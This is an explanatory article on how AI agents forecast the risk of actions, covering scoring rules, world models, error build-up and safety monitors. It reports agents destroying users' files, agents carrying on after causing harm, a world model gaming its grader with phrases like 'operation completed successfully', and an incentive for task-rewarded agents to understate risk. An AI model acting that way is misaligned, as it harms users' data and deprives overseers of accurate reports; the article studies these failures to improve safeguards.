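# Risk forecasting by AI agents: how it works and how reliable it is

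## What an agent's risk forecast contains and how it is scored

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over several steps, choosing actions and observing the result of each one. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from very large collections of text. They use tools to run commands on a computer, operate web pages, place orders or steer a robot. Some of these actions are hard to reverse. Risk forecasting means estimating, before an action runs, what harm it may cause. A risk is the probability of a harm together with its size. A hazard is a state or an action that can lead to harm. A state is the condition of the environment at one moment, as far as it matters to the task.

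Meteorologists and statisticians worked out how to judge probability forecasts long before AI agents existed, and the most common score dates from 1950. It is still unclear whether an agent's forecasts can become reliable enough to act on, especially in open-ended environments such as a personal computer or a household, where nobody can list every possible situation in advance.

### Where prediction enters the agent's cycle

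*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes an agent's work as a loop with two stages. In the planning stage, the agent proposes candidate actions, evaluates them and selects one. In the execution stage, it carries out that action and receives an observation from the environment, and then the loop starts again. Prediction happens during evaluation, which an agent can skip. Many early language agents just proposed an action and executed it. According to *Agents in the Large* (2026), frameworks still differ in whether they evaluate candidates at all and in how far they look ahead. Evaluating actions before choosing one is an older idea than language models, and Soar, a software architecture from 1987, proposed and evaluated possible operations before applying one.

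Suppose a user asks an agent to free 50 GB on a full laptop. The agent lists the largest directories, finds a 60 GB one named "old-runs" that nobody has opened for a year, and proposes deleting it. The command would finish in seconds, so a forecast must come between the proposal and the deletion to make a difference.

One way to fill that gap is a predictive guardrail, a check that predicts the consequences of a proposed action and can warn about it or block it before it runs. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model for this. The model receives the current state of the screen, the candidate action, the task, the most recent steps and a list of safety policies. It returns a description of the next state, a rougher description of the action's long-term effect on the task, and the policies that the action would violate. A fixed rule then converts the violations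 into a number r, and the agent may choose only among candidates whose r does not exceed a preset threshold. If no candidate passes, the agent receives the predicted risk as guidance and proposes again. Because r measures severity rather than probability, it can't be compared with observed frequencies or multiplied by the size of a harm.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 207 described a confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the report showed whether the user could recover, 40% of the harms could not be fully reversed. Where it showed how the agent reacted, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. These percentages are shares of reported accidents. Nobody counted the deletions that went well, so the base rate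 for file deletion (how often harm occurs across all cases) remains unknown.

### Four objects of forecast

The agent with the full disk could forecast the next state, meaning which files will be gone after the command runs. A world model is a model that predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed action. A single technical detail can make this prediction wrong. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* retells a developer's Reddit post, since deleted, about a coding agent that had to clear out an old test folder. The folder contained 614 "junctions", Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another place on the disk. The clean-up followed them and deleted 48,218 live files along with about 7,300 that it was supposed to remove.

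Predicting the next state doesn't establish whether that state is harmful. Two users can end up with the same 60 GB of free space after one loses clutter and the other loses the only copy of a year's experiments. Chen and colleagues argue against using world models alone for this reason, since judging a predicted state requires explicit policies about which outcomes count as bad. Either forecast can also fail while the other is correct. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an agent that tested a script's protection against dangerous deletions. The test correctly classed the home directory as a dangerous target, but the clean-up step afterwards reused the same variable name and deleted that directory. The agent had missed the effect of one line of code, even though the test had identified the hazard. The developer recovered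 most of his data from other records.

An agent may also forecast its own success, here the chance that it will free 50 GB. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, write this as P(IS), "probability that I succeed", and define it as the probability that an agent running on a particular model completes a particular task, given the information available at the time. This forecast is a poor guide to harm, because an agent could free the space by deleting the only copy of a thesis.

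Finally, the forecast includes events in the outside world, which the agent does not control, such as whether the backup service will still exist next year or whether an auditor will ask for the old runs. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested the ability to predict outside events in isolation, using 3,000 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket.

A risk estimate often needs several of these. Say the agent puts the chance that "old-runs" holds the only copy of something at 2% and, if it does, the chance that the user will need that copy at 10%. The chance of a harmful deletion is then 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%, and an error in either factor causes a proportional error in the result. The factors also differ in how soon anyone can check them. A file listing shows the next state within seconds, while the user may discover the loss after a year or never.

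### Measuring a set of forecasts

A single outcome tells us little about the quality of a forecast. If an agent gives a deletion a 5% risk and the deletion turns out to be harmless, the forecast may or may not have been accurate. All the usual measures therefore need many forecasts with their outcomes. In what follows, q is the forecast probability of harm, and y is the outcome, with y = 1 if harm occurs and y = 0 if it does not. If a developer replays 100 proposed deletions on copies of users' disks and finds that 5 destroy something the user needs, the base rate of harm is 5%.

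The simplest measures treat each forecast as a flag or no flag:

accuracy = correct verdicts / all actions

recall = harmful actions flagged / all harmful actions

precision = harmful actions flagged / all actions flagged

If 5 of every 100 steps are risky, a checker that always answers "safe" is 95% accurate but catches none of the risky steps, so its recall is zero. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this problem in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, where seven models predicted risky steps in recorded runs of digital office work and simulated household tasks. A model could miss many of the risky steps and still have fairly high accuracy, because most steps were harmless.

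Probabilities allow finer measures. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes calibration from discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 20% of the actions with a 20% forecast should turn out harmful. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to harmful actions than to safe ones. In the example, where 5% of the deletions are harmful, a forecast of 5% for every deletion is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing between directories.

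The usual number for calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts the forecasts into groups of similar size, called bins, and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average forecast in bin b − share of harmful actions in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b and n the number in total. For discrimination the usual number is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the rate of false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half:

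AUROC = P(q_harmful > q_safe) + ½ P(q_harmful = q_safe).

Guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score covers both properties in one number, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (q − y)².

A better forecaster gives ten of the same 100 deletions a 40% chance of harm, and 4 of those are harmful. It gives the other ninety a 1.1% chance, and 1 of those is harmful. Its squared errors add up to 4 × 0.6² + 6 × 0.4² = 2.40 for the ten and 1 × 0.989² + 89 × 0.011² ≈ 0.99 for the ninety, so its Brier score is 3.39/100, or about 0.034. The table compares the three forecasters, with every forecast above 10% flagged.

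| Forecast | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for all ("always safe") | 95% | 0% | no flags | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.0500 |
| 5% for all | 95% | 0% | no flags | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0475 |
| 40% for ten, 1.1% for ninety | 93% | 80% | 40% | 0.0001 | 0.87 | 0.034 |

The forecaster that finds four of the five harmful deletions has the lowest accuracy of the three, because its six false alarms outnumber its four hits. False alarms matter more as the harm gets rarer.

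Each of the finer measures has a blind spot too. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Divide all of them by a hundred, so that 40% becomes 0.4%, and the AUROC is still 0.87. ECE depends on the bins. If the forecaster gives its 40% to ten deletions that are all safe and 1.1% to the rest, the average forecast is still 5%, and an analyst who puts all 100 in one bin gets an ECE near zero. With two bins the same forecasts have an ECE of 0.08. Dimitriadis and colleagues criticise ECE for this reason, and they split the average score instead:

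Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

The uncertainty term, 0.0475 in the example, is the score a forecaster would get by always predicting the base rate. The better forecaster has almost no miscalibration, and subtracting 0.0136 for its discrimination gives a score of 0.034.

Uncertainty depends on the set of questions, so Brier scores from different sets are not directly comparable. On the betting questions of Li and colleagues, the constant forecast scored 0.216, and four of Anthropic's Claude models, which saw only the question, scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on events after the cutoff date. These scores are several times higher than 0.034 because the outcomes were much closer to an even split, so the useful measure is the gain over the constant forecast. That gain can be negative, as it was for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues. Before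 starting a coding task, the model put its chance of success at 99% on average, but it succeeded in 22% of the tasks. Its Brier score was 0.77, while a constant forecast of 22% would have scored 0.17.

### Why a proper scoring rule rewards the real belief

A score is also an incentive, for a person who wants a good record and for a model that a developer trains to improve its score. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing the probability it really holds, and strictly proper if every other announcement does worse. This is the definition that Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, give, and the Brier score passes the strict version. Let p be the forecaster's real belief that a deletion is harmful and q the number it announces. With probability p the penalty is (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it is q². The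 expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p). The other term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20% has an expected penalty of 0.16 if it announces 20% and 0.1825 if it announces 5%.

It is easy to pick a scoring rule that is not proper, meaning that a forecaster can expect a better score by reporting something other than its true belief. One example is a rule that penalises the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. If a forecaster believes the probability of harm is p and reports q, its expected penalty is p + q(1 − 2p). For any p below 50%, this is smallest at q = 0, so a forecaster who thinks a deletion has a 20% chance of destroying someone's work does best by reporting 0%. Nearly every harm an agent has to forecast has a probability below 50%, so this rule would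 train it to report no risk for those harms. Accuracy with a cutoff at 50% is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes the risk is 1% scores just as well by reporting 49%.

Training a model on the Brier score pushes its forecast towards the frequency of harm among the cases it cannot tell apart, whether or not the model is honest in the human sense. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, applies the same derivation to a model's confidence in its own answers and shows that the best number to report is the probability that the answer is right. The derivation relies on the score being the forecaster's only reward. If an agent is also rewarded for finishing the task, and may proceed only when its risk forecast is low, it has an incentive to understate the risk, and no scoring rule removes that incentive by itself.

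### The threshold for acting without asking

Return to the agent and the directory. It can delete "old-runs" now or ask the user first. Let asking cost c, the value of the user's time and of the delay, and assume that asking always prevents the harm. Let the harm have size L and probability p. Acting unasked then has an expected cost of pL and asking has a certain cost of c, so the agent should act unasked only when

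pL < c, or equivalently p < c/L.

If asking a question costs $2 and losing the data would cost $10,000, the agent should ask when the probability of loss is above 2/10,000, or 0.02%. The two-factor calculation above gave an estimate of 0.2%, which is ten times that threshold, so the agent should ask before going ahead.

The assumption that asking the user prevents the harm is generous. The approval prompts that Zhong and colleagues examined show the user a command but not its effect on the files, and users who see many prompts often approve them without checking. If a question prevents the harm only half the time, its benefit halves, so the threshold for asking doubles to 1 in 2,500 and the agent has reason to ask less often.

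At a threshold of 1 in 5,000, the better forecaster in the table saves the user nothing compared with a forecast of 5% for every deletion. Its lowest number is 1.1%, which is 55 times the threshold, so with either forecaster the agent asks every time, at a cost of $200 for the 100 deletions. ("Always safe" costs $50,000.) The better forecaster does save money when the harm is smaller. If the directories hold caches that someone can rebuild for $100, the threshold is 2%. With the same forecasts, the agent then asks about ten deletions and runs ninety without asking, one of which does damage. The total cost is $120, which is $80 less than asking every time.

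The Brier score hides this because it averages over all possible thresholds. Dimitriadis and colleagues show that it weights every threshold between 0 and 1 equally, so all the thresholds below 1% together get one hundredth of the weight. If an agent puts the risk of a kind of deletion at 0.01% when the real risk is 0.1%, its expected Brier score worsens by (0.001 − 0.0001)², less than one millionth. But the agent also goes ahead without asking each time, at an expected cost of $10, when asking would have cost $2.

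Something similar happens with real forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared day-ahead solar flare forecasts from the Korean Space Weather Agency and Trinity College Dublin. The Korean forecasts had the better Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193 (lower is better). But the Dublin forecasts led to smaller losses at decision thresholds up to about 30%, and the Korean ones did better only at high thresholds. A user facing a severe harm, who should act even when its probability is low, would have picked the wrong service by comparing Brier scores.

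For an agent that acts alone, forecasts must be correct near the threshold c/L to be reliable. When the agent forecasts a risk below c/L, harm must occur less often than c/L, and enough actions must have forecasts below c/L for the agent to be useful. Forecasts can be correct on average without meeting either condition.

One response is to switch to the logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −ln q when the harm occurs and −ln(1 − q) when it does not. This score puts far more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, and its penalty is infinite if the harm occurs after a forecast of zero. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that it gives too much weight to small differences between small probabilities. That objection seems weak here, because an agent with a threshold of 1 in 5,000 has to tell 0.01% from 0.1%, though he may be right about weather or elections. A more direct option uses a result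 in Dawid and Musio that practically any decision problem yields a proper scoring rule if each forecast's penalty is the loss from the action it recommends. In the disk-space case, the penalty is $2 for every question and $10,000 for every harmful deletion that the agent ran without asking. This score measures what the user cares about, but it needs many thousands of recorded deletions to distinguish a risk of 1 in 5,000 from one several times larger.

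## Predicting what an action will change

Before an agent can compare a risk with its threshold, it has to predict what the action will change. It uses a world model to do this. For agents that run on language models, the world model's input and output are usually text.

### From a command to a predicted result

The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, which presents a world model from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, writes the prediction as

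ô_(t+1) = f(c, o_1 … o_t, a_1 … a_t).

Here c describes the environment, o_1 to o_t are the observations so far, and a_1 to a_t are the actions, ending with the one the agent proposes. The output ô is the predicted observation. For a Linux terminal, c gives the operating system, the installed packages and the free disk space. The action is a series of keystrokes, and the output is the text the terminal would show. The same model covers web pages, Android phones, desktop systems, search engines, code repositories and other software tools, and each screen is written out as a list of its elements.

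An observation can leave out most of the state. On Linux, a command that deletes the directory "old-runs" normally prints nothing when it succeeds, so a model that predicts no output gets the observation exactly right, whatever the directory held. To forecast risk, the agent needs to know which files will be gone, and the terminal shows that only if someone lists the directory afterwards.

A web page poses the opposite problem, because most of it stays the same after a click. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a world model to predict only what changes. Their software matched page elements before and after each action and listed those that appeared, vanished or changed. A language model turned the list into a short description, which the world model learned to predict instead of a page of about 4,000 tokens (word pieces).

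To predict further ahead, the agent chooses a possible next action and runs the world model again, using the predicted state in place of the real one. It can repeat this to produce a forecast of k steps, called a rollout.

### Four ways to get a prediction

The simplest way to predict what a command will do is to ask a general language model, whose training data includes a lot of text about file systems and online shops. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls this implicit world modelling. The paper also describes an alternative, fine-tuning, which means training the model further on recorded interactions so that it learns from what followed each action.

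A developer or a language model can also write the simulator as a program that keeps the state in variables and changes it by explicit rules. *PatchWorld* (2026) builds such programs, which run without a language model. People can read and correct the rules, but the forecast will omit any consequence that no rule covers. In five-step rollouts, with each prediction fed back as the next observation, the best version of PatchWorld averaged a word-overlap score of 0.58 out of 1 across seven environments.

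Finally, the agent can run the command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and observe the result instead of predicting it. A trial on a full copy of the disk would have exposed the Windows junctions that led a clean-up into live files, provided the copy reproduced them. But an agent can't copy somebody else's web shop, and a sandbox without a network connection won't show what a command does to a remote server.

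### Early planning on the web

In 2024, two groups tested web agents that chose actions by predicting the page each would lead to, and their main results measure completed tasks. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o propose several actions and describe the change each would cause. The same model then graded each predicted outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The agent took the action with the highest average grade, looked at the real page and repeated the process.

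Adding predictions raised the agent's success rate from 17.6% to 23.6% on VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on three websites that the testers host, and from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks on live websites. An agent that tried actions for real and reset the sandbox after each failure did slightly better on VisualWebArena, at 26.2%. But it took 12 to 17 minutes per task, compared with three to four for the agent with predictions, and it could not work on live sites because nobody can reset them.

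Gu and colleagues also tested the world models separately. At 141 points in recorded tasks, they checked whether the predicted result of the correct action scored at least as high as the predicted results of the wrong ones. GPT-4o passed at 81% of these points. The test is lenient because a tie counts as a pass. It also checks only the ranking, so a predicted page could show the wrong price or refund terms and still pass.

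Chae and colleagues showed four prompted models a web page and an action, then asked which of two similar pages would follow. The models were right 54.75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate test, GPT-4o picked the correct action out of ten in 53% of cases without seeing the actions' outcomes and in 73% with them, so good predictions would have been useful.

With the trained world model, an agent running on GPT-4o completed 16.6% of 812 web tasks, up from 12.8%. A smaller comparison on 200 tasks showed no sign that poor predictions are better than none, though each percentage point is only two tasks. The agent completed 18.0% without any predicted outcomes, 17.5% with a prompted world model, 14.5% with one trained to predict whole pages and 22.0% with one trained on the differences between pages. When Chae and colleagues sorted 50 wrong predictions by type,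 42% contained made-up details, such as products the shop did not sell. Another 24% were true but too vague to be useful.

### How often the next state is right

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both prediction accuracy and task success in five text environments. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real response exactly. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large general model from Anthropic, with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned on tens of thousands of recorded episodes per environment.

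| Environment | Claude, no examples | Claude, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

Part of the gap is probably due to wording, because exact-match scoring counts a synonym as wrong, just like a false prediction. But wording can't explain all of it, since on StableToolBench even a score for shared words gave Claude 13 out of 100 and the fine-tuned model 79. More importantly, accuracy stopped improving after about 20,000 episodes in the three environments with fixed rules, but was still rising at 160,000 on StableToolBench. A personal computer resembles StableToolBench more than it resembles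 a text adventure.

A forecaster can also score well on average and still fail to predict change. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts on CEO-Bench, a simulated company with cash, subscribers and open problems. One step ahead, repeating the current figures scored 90.1 out of 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 92.7. Most of the score came from things that stayed the same, much as an "always safe" checker gets its accuracy from the harmless steps.

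*CivWorldBench* (2026) tests how well models predict the effect of an intervention on a simulated world. Most models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, but nearly all did worse on its size than a baseline that assumed no effect. This is a serious weakness for risk forecasting, because risk depends on how large a harm would be as well as how likely it is. *World Agent* (2026), which tests whether models can keep the record of a simulated world correct as events unfold, found a similar weakness. All eight models did worst at checking causal relations.

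The Qwen Team trained its world model on more than 10 million recorded interactions and tested how well it predicts the next observation from the real history up to that point. Another language model compares each prediction with the true observation and grades it from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. Factuality remained the lowest grade throughout the last stage of training. Because every test starts from the real history, the grades do not measure how fast a rollout, in which the model builds on its own predictions, would go wrong. The team also measured task success, but for agents that it trained with the world model's help.

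During training, the Qwen model learned to raise its grades by inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into its predictions. The developers responded by checking some of the outputs with code and by requiring exact matches where only one output is possible. A world model that still inserted such phrases would be dangerous in a risk check, because it would report success for the actions that the agent needs to know will fail.

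The choice of training data can create a similar bias. Gu and colleagues removed failed interactions and potentially harmful content from the 3.1 million examples for their world model. The Qwen Team dropped screen recordings with missing files or server errors, and cut loops in which an agent repeated a faulty command. These filters make sense for a model of normal operation, but they remove examples of things going wrong. *MLE-World* (2026), which predicts what a machine-learning program will output before it runs, keeps failed runs in its training data to preserve such examples. Its developers note that a world model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on buggy programs, where agents most need its predictions.

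### Errors over several steps

Suppose a world model has a 98% chance of predicting each step correctly and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets every step right is then about 67% for a 20-step prediction (0.98^20) and about 36% for a 50-step prediction (0.98^50). To get all 20 steps right 99% of the time, it would need 99.95% accuracy per step.

Real errors are rarely independent. If they cluster in a few difficult environments, more rollouts are free of errors than the formula gives. A rollout with errors may also be good enough for the task. Li, Wang and colleagues let agents work inside the world model and then replayed their actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agents' ordinary success rate. It averaged between 0.91 and 0.96 in the three environments with fixed rules and 0.67 in WebShop. At 79% accuracy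 per step, the world model would predict only 31% of five-step shopping trips without any error, so many errors evidently did not prevent a successful purchase. Some errors, such as a wrong delivery date, could still matter to the user.

The ratio also depends on which agent is acting. In SciWorld, the weaker GPT-4o-mini had a ratio of 0.49 with a world model trained only on GPT-4o's episodes. Training the model on episodes from four different agents raised the ratio to 0.81. Weak agents take odd actions that don't appear in a strong agent's episodes, and these are often the ones that need checking.

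Where the state consists of quantities, such as a bank balance or the position of a robot arm, the size of the error counts too. Let each step add a new error of at most ε and multiply the inherited error by at most L. After H steps the error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a bound on how much error can build up when an agent predicts several steps ahead. The bound depends on L, the most by which the environment can multiply the difference between two states in one step. If each step adds an error of at most ε, the total after twenty steps can reach about 57ε when L = 1.1. When L = 0.9, it stays below 9ε because the environment shrinks differences, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

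One remedy is to predict the distant state directly. The model receives the starting state and all k actions at once and returns only the final state, so its own predictions are never fed back to it. However, one model must then learn to predict over many distances, and an error can't be traced to a particular step. Wang and colleagues propose a compromise in which the model lists the changes each action causes, all in a single answer, and ordinary code applies them to the starting state. To make the distances comparable, they had every method predict the same moments from starting points one to ten steps earlier. Scores are out of 100.

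| Test | Step by step | Direct | List of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, 1 step ahead | 94.5 | 97.0 | 96.4 |
| ScienceWorld, 10 steps ahead | 73.7 | 79.6 | 89.4 |
| CEO-Bench, 1 step ahead | 92.5 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| CEO-Bench, 10 steps ahead | 70.3 | 74.8 | 81.7 |

Avoiding feedback explains only part of the last column's lead. The method also condenses the history into a written summary of the state, and a step-by-step model with the same kind of summary reached 85.4 on ScienceWorld at ten steps. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) also finds that errors grow more slowly when a model carries forward only a compact state than when it also rereads its own predicted history. Step-by-step prediction can still be the best choice at short range. In text adventures, its average error for the game score was 0.2 points one step ahead, compared with 1.3 for the list of changes.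 At 20 steps, step-by-step prediction had the larger error, 4.7 points compared with 2.2.

Wang and colleagues then added a false fact, a weekly loss of $5,000, to the starting state of the simulated company. The step-by-step model lost between 8 and 14 points at every forecast distance. The damage didn't grow much with distance, so a single false fact can spoil a long forecast even if its effect doesn't compound. The list-of-changes method lost 1.7 points on average. It lost 5.4 before its final training, so its structure alone doesn't explain the difference between the two methods.

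Another of their tests is more relevant to choosing between actions. They continued the same company history along three branches, including aggressive growth and cost cutting, and checked whether each prediction was closer to the outcome of its own branch than to the outcomes of the others. After they corrected for how similar the branches were, only the list-of-changes method passed. The two ordinary methods, which had scored reasonably well on average, did worse than a forecaster that could not see the actions. An agent that used them to compare deleting a directory with archiving it might get plausible forecasts that hardly depended on the choice.

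Searching through many options makes the errors worse. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how a planner can favour plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, completed every TextWorld task inside the world model, but only 69% of the tasks when Li, Wang and colleagues replayed its actions in the real game. A guardrail that requests new proposals until one passes has the same weakness. If every way to free the disk would destroy something, and the world model misses the loss 2% of the time, independently for each proposal, the chance that at least one proposal passes rises from 2% with one proposal to 18% with ten. Running several world models and treating disagreement as a warning, as the textbook suggests, helps only when they don't all miss the same thing.

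### When a fresh observation comes too late

Agents usually limit accumulated error by checking the real environment again. Gu and colleagues' agent replaced its predicted page with the real one after every action, and it did best when it predicted only one step ahead. With two or three steps its advantage shrank, because the model proposed follow-up actions that the predicted page did not offer, and all the options began to look promising. In WebShop, the consistency ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1 when the rollout began with real search results, because the world model could predict what followed from those results but not what the shop had in stock.

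An agent can correct a wrong prediction if it observes what was wrong while it can still change course. An agent that plans to inspect "old-runs", copy it to another disk, check the copy and then delete the original can recover at any of the first three steps. If it deletes first, it can only discover the loss afterward. Even a timely check may miss the error, for example when a listing shows a junction as an ordinary folder.

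Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether an agent does better if it checks an irreversible step before taking it. In WebShop the session ends at checkout, so a wrong purchase is final. The agent first simulated the checkout in the world model, bought the item only if the model predicted success, and otherwise kept shopping. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 64%. With up to 50, Claude's gain fell to one percentage point. The researchers suspect that repeated checking leads the agent into situations the world model does not cover. They measured only task success, so it is unknown how many wrong purchases the check prevented and how many good ones it delayed.

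If the agent with the full disk looks at the directory just before deleting it, it has to predict only one step instead of 20. At 98% accuracy per step, that raises the chance of a wholly correct prediction from 67% to 98%. But if one in twenty wrong predictions misses the loss of something valuable, the remaining risk is 0.1%, five times the 0.02% threshold for deleting without asking. The agent could instead move the directory to the recycle bin, where it can be restored, but that frees no space until someone empties the bin.

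## Recognising a danger in a current or predicted state

An agent can predict correctly that "old-runs" will be gone and still not know whether the user will mind. It has to judge separately whether its current state, or one its world model predicts, is dangerous. Developers have based this judgement on written rules, a language model's list of possible consequences, statistics from recorded runs, and a learned measure of how close the agent is to failure.

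### Written rules

The simplest check compares a state with a list of conditions that must or must not hold. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a safety test for household robots, expresses each rule both as a question ("Is the stove turned off?") and as a logical condition that a simulator can check. Each rule has a trigger that determines when it applies. For example, the robot must remove the stains from a plate before putting an apple on it, but must turn off the stove after using it. Checking only the final state would pass a robot that served the apple on a dirty plate and wiped the plate afterwards.

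People can read and correct such rules, and they can see which broken rule triggered an alarm. But checking a rule may require a fact that the agent doesn't have. For example, an agent told "Never delete the only copy of a file" can't tell from a directory listing whether another copy exists elsewhere. Rules can also trigger too late. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, point out that a rule against collisions is little use to a car once a collision is unavoidable. Applying the rule to a predicted state gives an earlier alarm, but the alarm is then only as reliable as the prediction.

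### Asking what could go wrong

A language model can also look for harms that nobody has written down. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this for advice in *Beyond Reactive Safety*. One model drafts an answer to a user, and a second model lists events that could follow if the user acted on it, then events that could follow from each of those, and so on. It labels every event with a likelihood and a severity (low, medium or high) and a time frame from days to years. For the most likely and most severe events, it names the groups of people affected and describes their concerns. The first model uses this material to rewrite its answer. In the full-disk example, such a search might turn up a colleague whose published results depend on the old runs.

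Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 100 prompts that look harmless but could lead to indirect harm, and report an improvement of over 20% in recognising them. They also tried a case based on the Volkswagen scandal, in which a carmaker's engineer asks for software that detects emissions tests and adjusts the engine. The first draft explained how to build the software, but after the second model predicted investigations and a public outcry, the revised answer advised against it. The researchers left out names and dates to keep the model from recalling the scandal, but a model trained on news reports could probably have recognised it anyway.

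The search soon needs a lot of computation, since predicting five events from each one gives 625 events at the fourth level. Of the errors the researchers found in the predicted chains, 71.6% were causal, and they call causality the most critical challenge. The method also doesn't model how uncertain each chain is. Four "medium" events in a row have a joint probability of about 6% if "medium" means 50% each time, but 0.01% if it means 10%. An agent that should ask when the probability is above 0.02% can't tell from these labels whether to ask.

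### The probability of reaching an unsafe state

ProbGuard, called Pro2Guard in an earlier version of the paper, estimates a probability from recorded runs. An expert first defines the unsafe state using yes-or-no variables. If the rule is that a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, the variables are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of their values is one state. The software counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state. In an example from Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, so the software assigns that move a probability of 16.85%. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one.

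A small chain shows how risk builds up. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 2% chance of causing harm, a 10% chance of finishing safely and an 88% chance of carrying on in the same state. Let h be the probability that it eventually causes harm. Either the harm happens now, or the agent carries on and faces the same probability again:

h = 0.02 + 0.88h, so h = 0.02/0.12 ≈ 17%.

The agent takes about eight steps per task on average, so a small risk at each step adds up to a one-in-six risk per task. Larger chains need one such equation for each state. ProbGuard intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. That probability is 83% in this example, so ProbGuard would intervene with a threshold of 90% but not with one of 70%.

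Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to the agent's prompt and let it reconsider.

| Response and threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
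| Stop below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

In driving simulations, the monitor warned of every violation in seven scenarios. At a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, and the shortest left no time to act. At 50%, the false-alarm rate was 75%. At 70%, the longest warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor flagged every safe drive.

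The estimates rest on only 30 recorded runs per task or scenario. If 5 of 30 runs end in harm, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that a household model would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error of at most ten percentage points. An error of that size is still far too large for a threshold of 1 in 5,000.

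Rare harms cause another problem. ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation for every possible move so that a move missing from the runs doesn't get a probability of zero. If a state has three possible next states and the harmful one never occurs in 184 steps, its estimated probability is 1/187, or about 0.5%. This estimate comes entirely from the imaginary observation, but it is 27 times the threshold for deleting "old-runs" without asking.

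### A learned safety value

Control engineers ask whether an agent can still avoid failure from where it is now. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply this idea to language-model agents. They define a margin ℓ(s), which measures how far a state s is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the cart total. The safety value is the worst margin the agent will meet if it behaves as safely as it can from now on:

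V(z) = max over policies of [min over t of ℓ(s_t)].

A policy is a way of choosing actions, and z is the model's internal representation of what it has read, a long list of numbers. If V is negative, no choice of actions can prevent failure. Q(z, a) is the value after a proposed action a. The guardrail lets the action run if Q is positive and otherwise replaces it with the action with the highest Q. It learns Q from simulated episodes, in which the value of an action is roughly the smaller of the margin right after the action and the best value still available from there.

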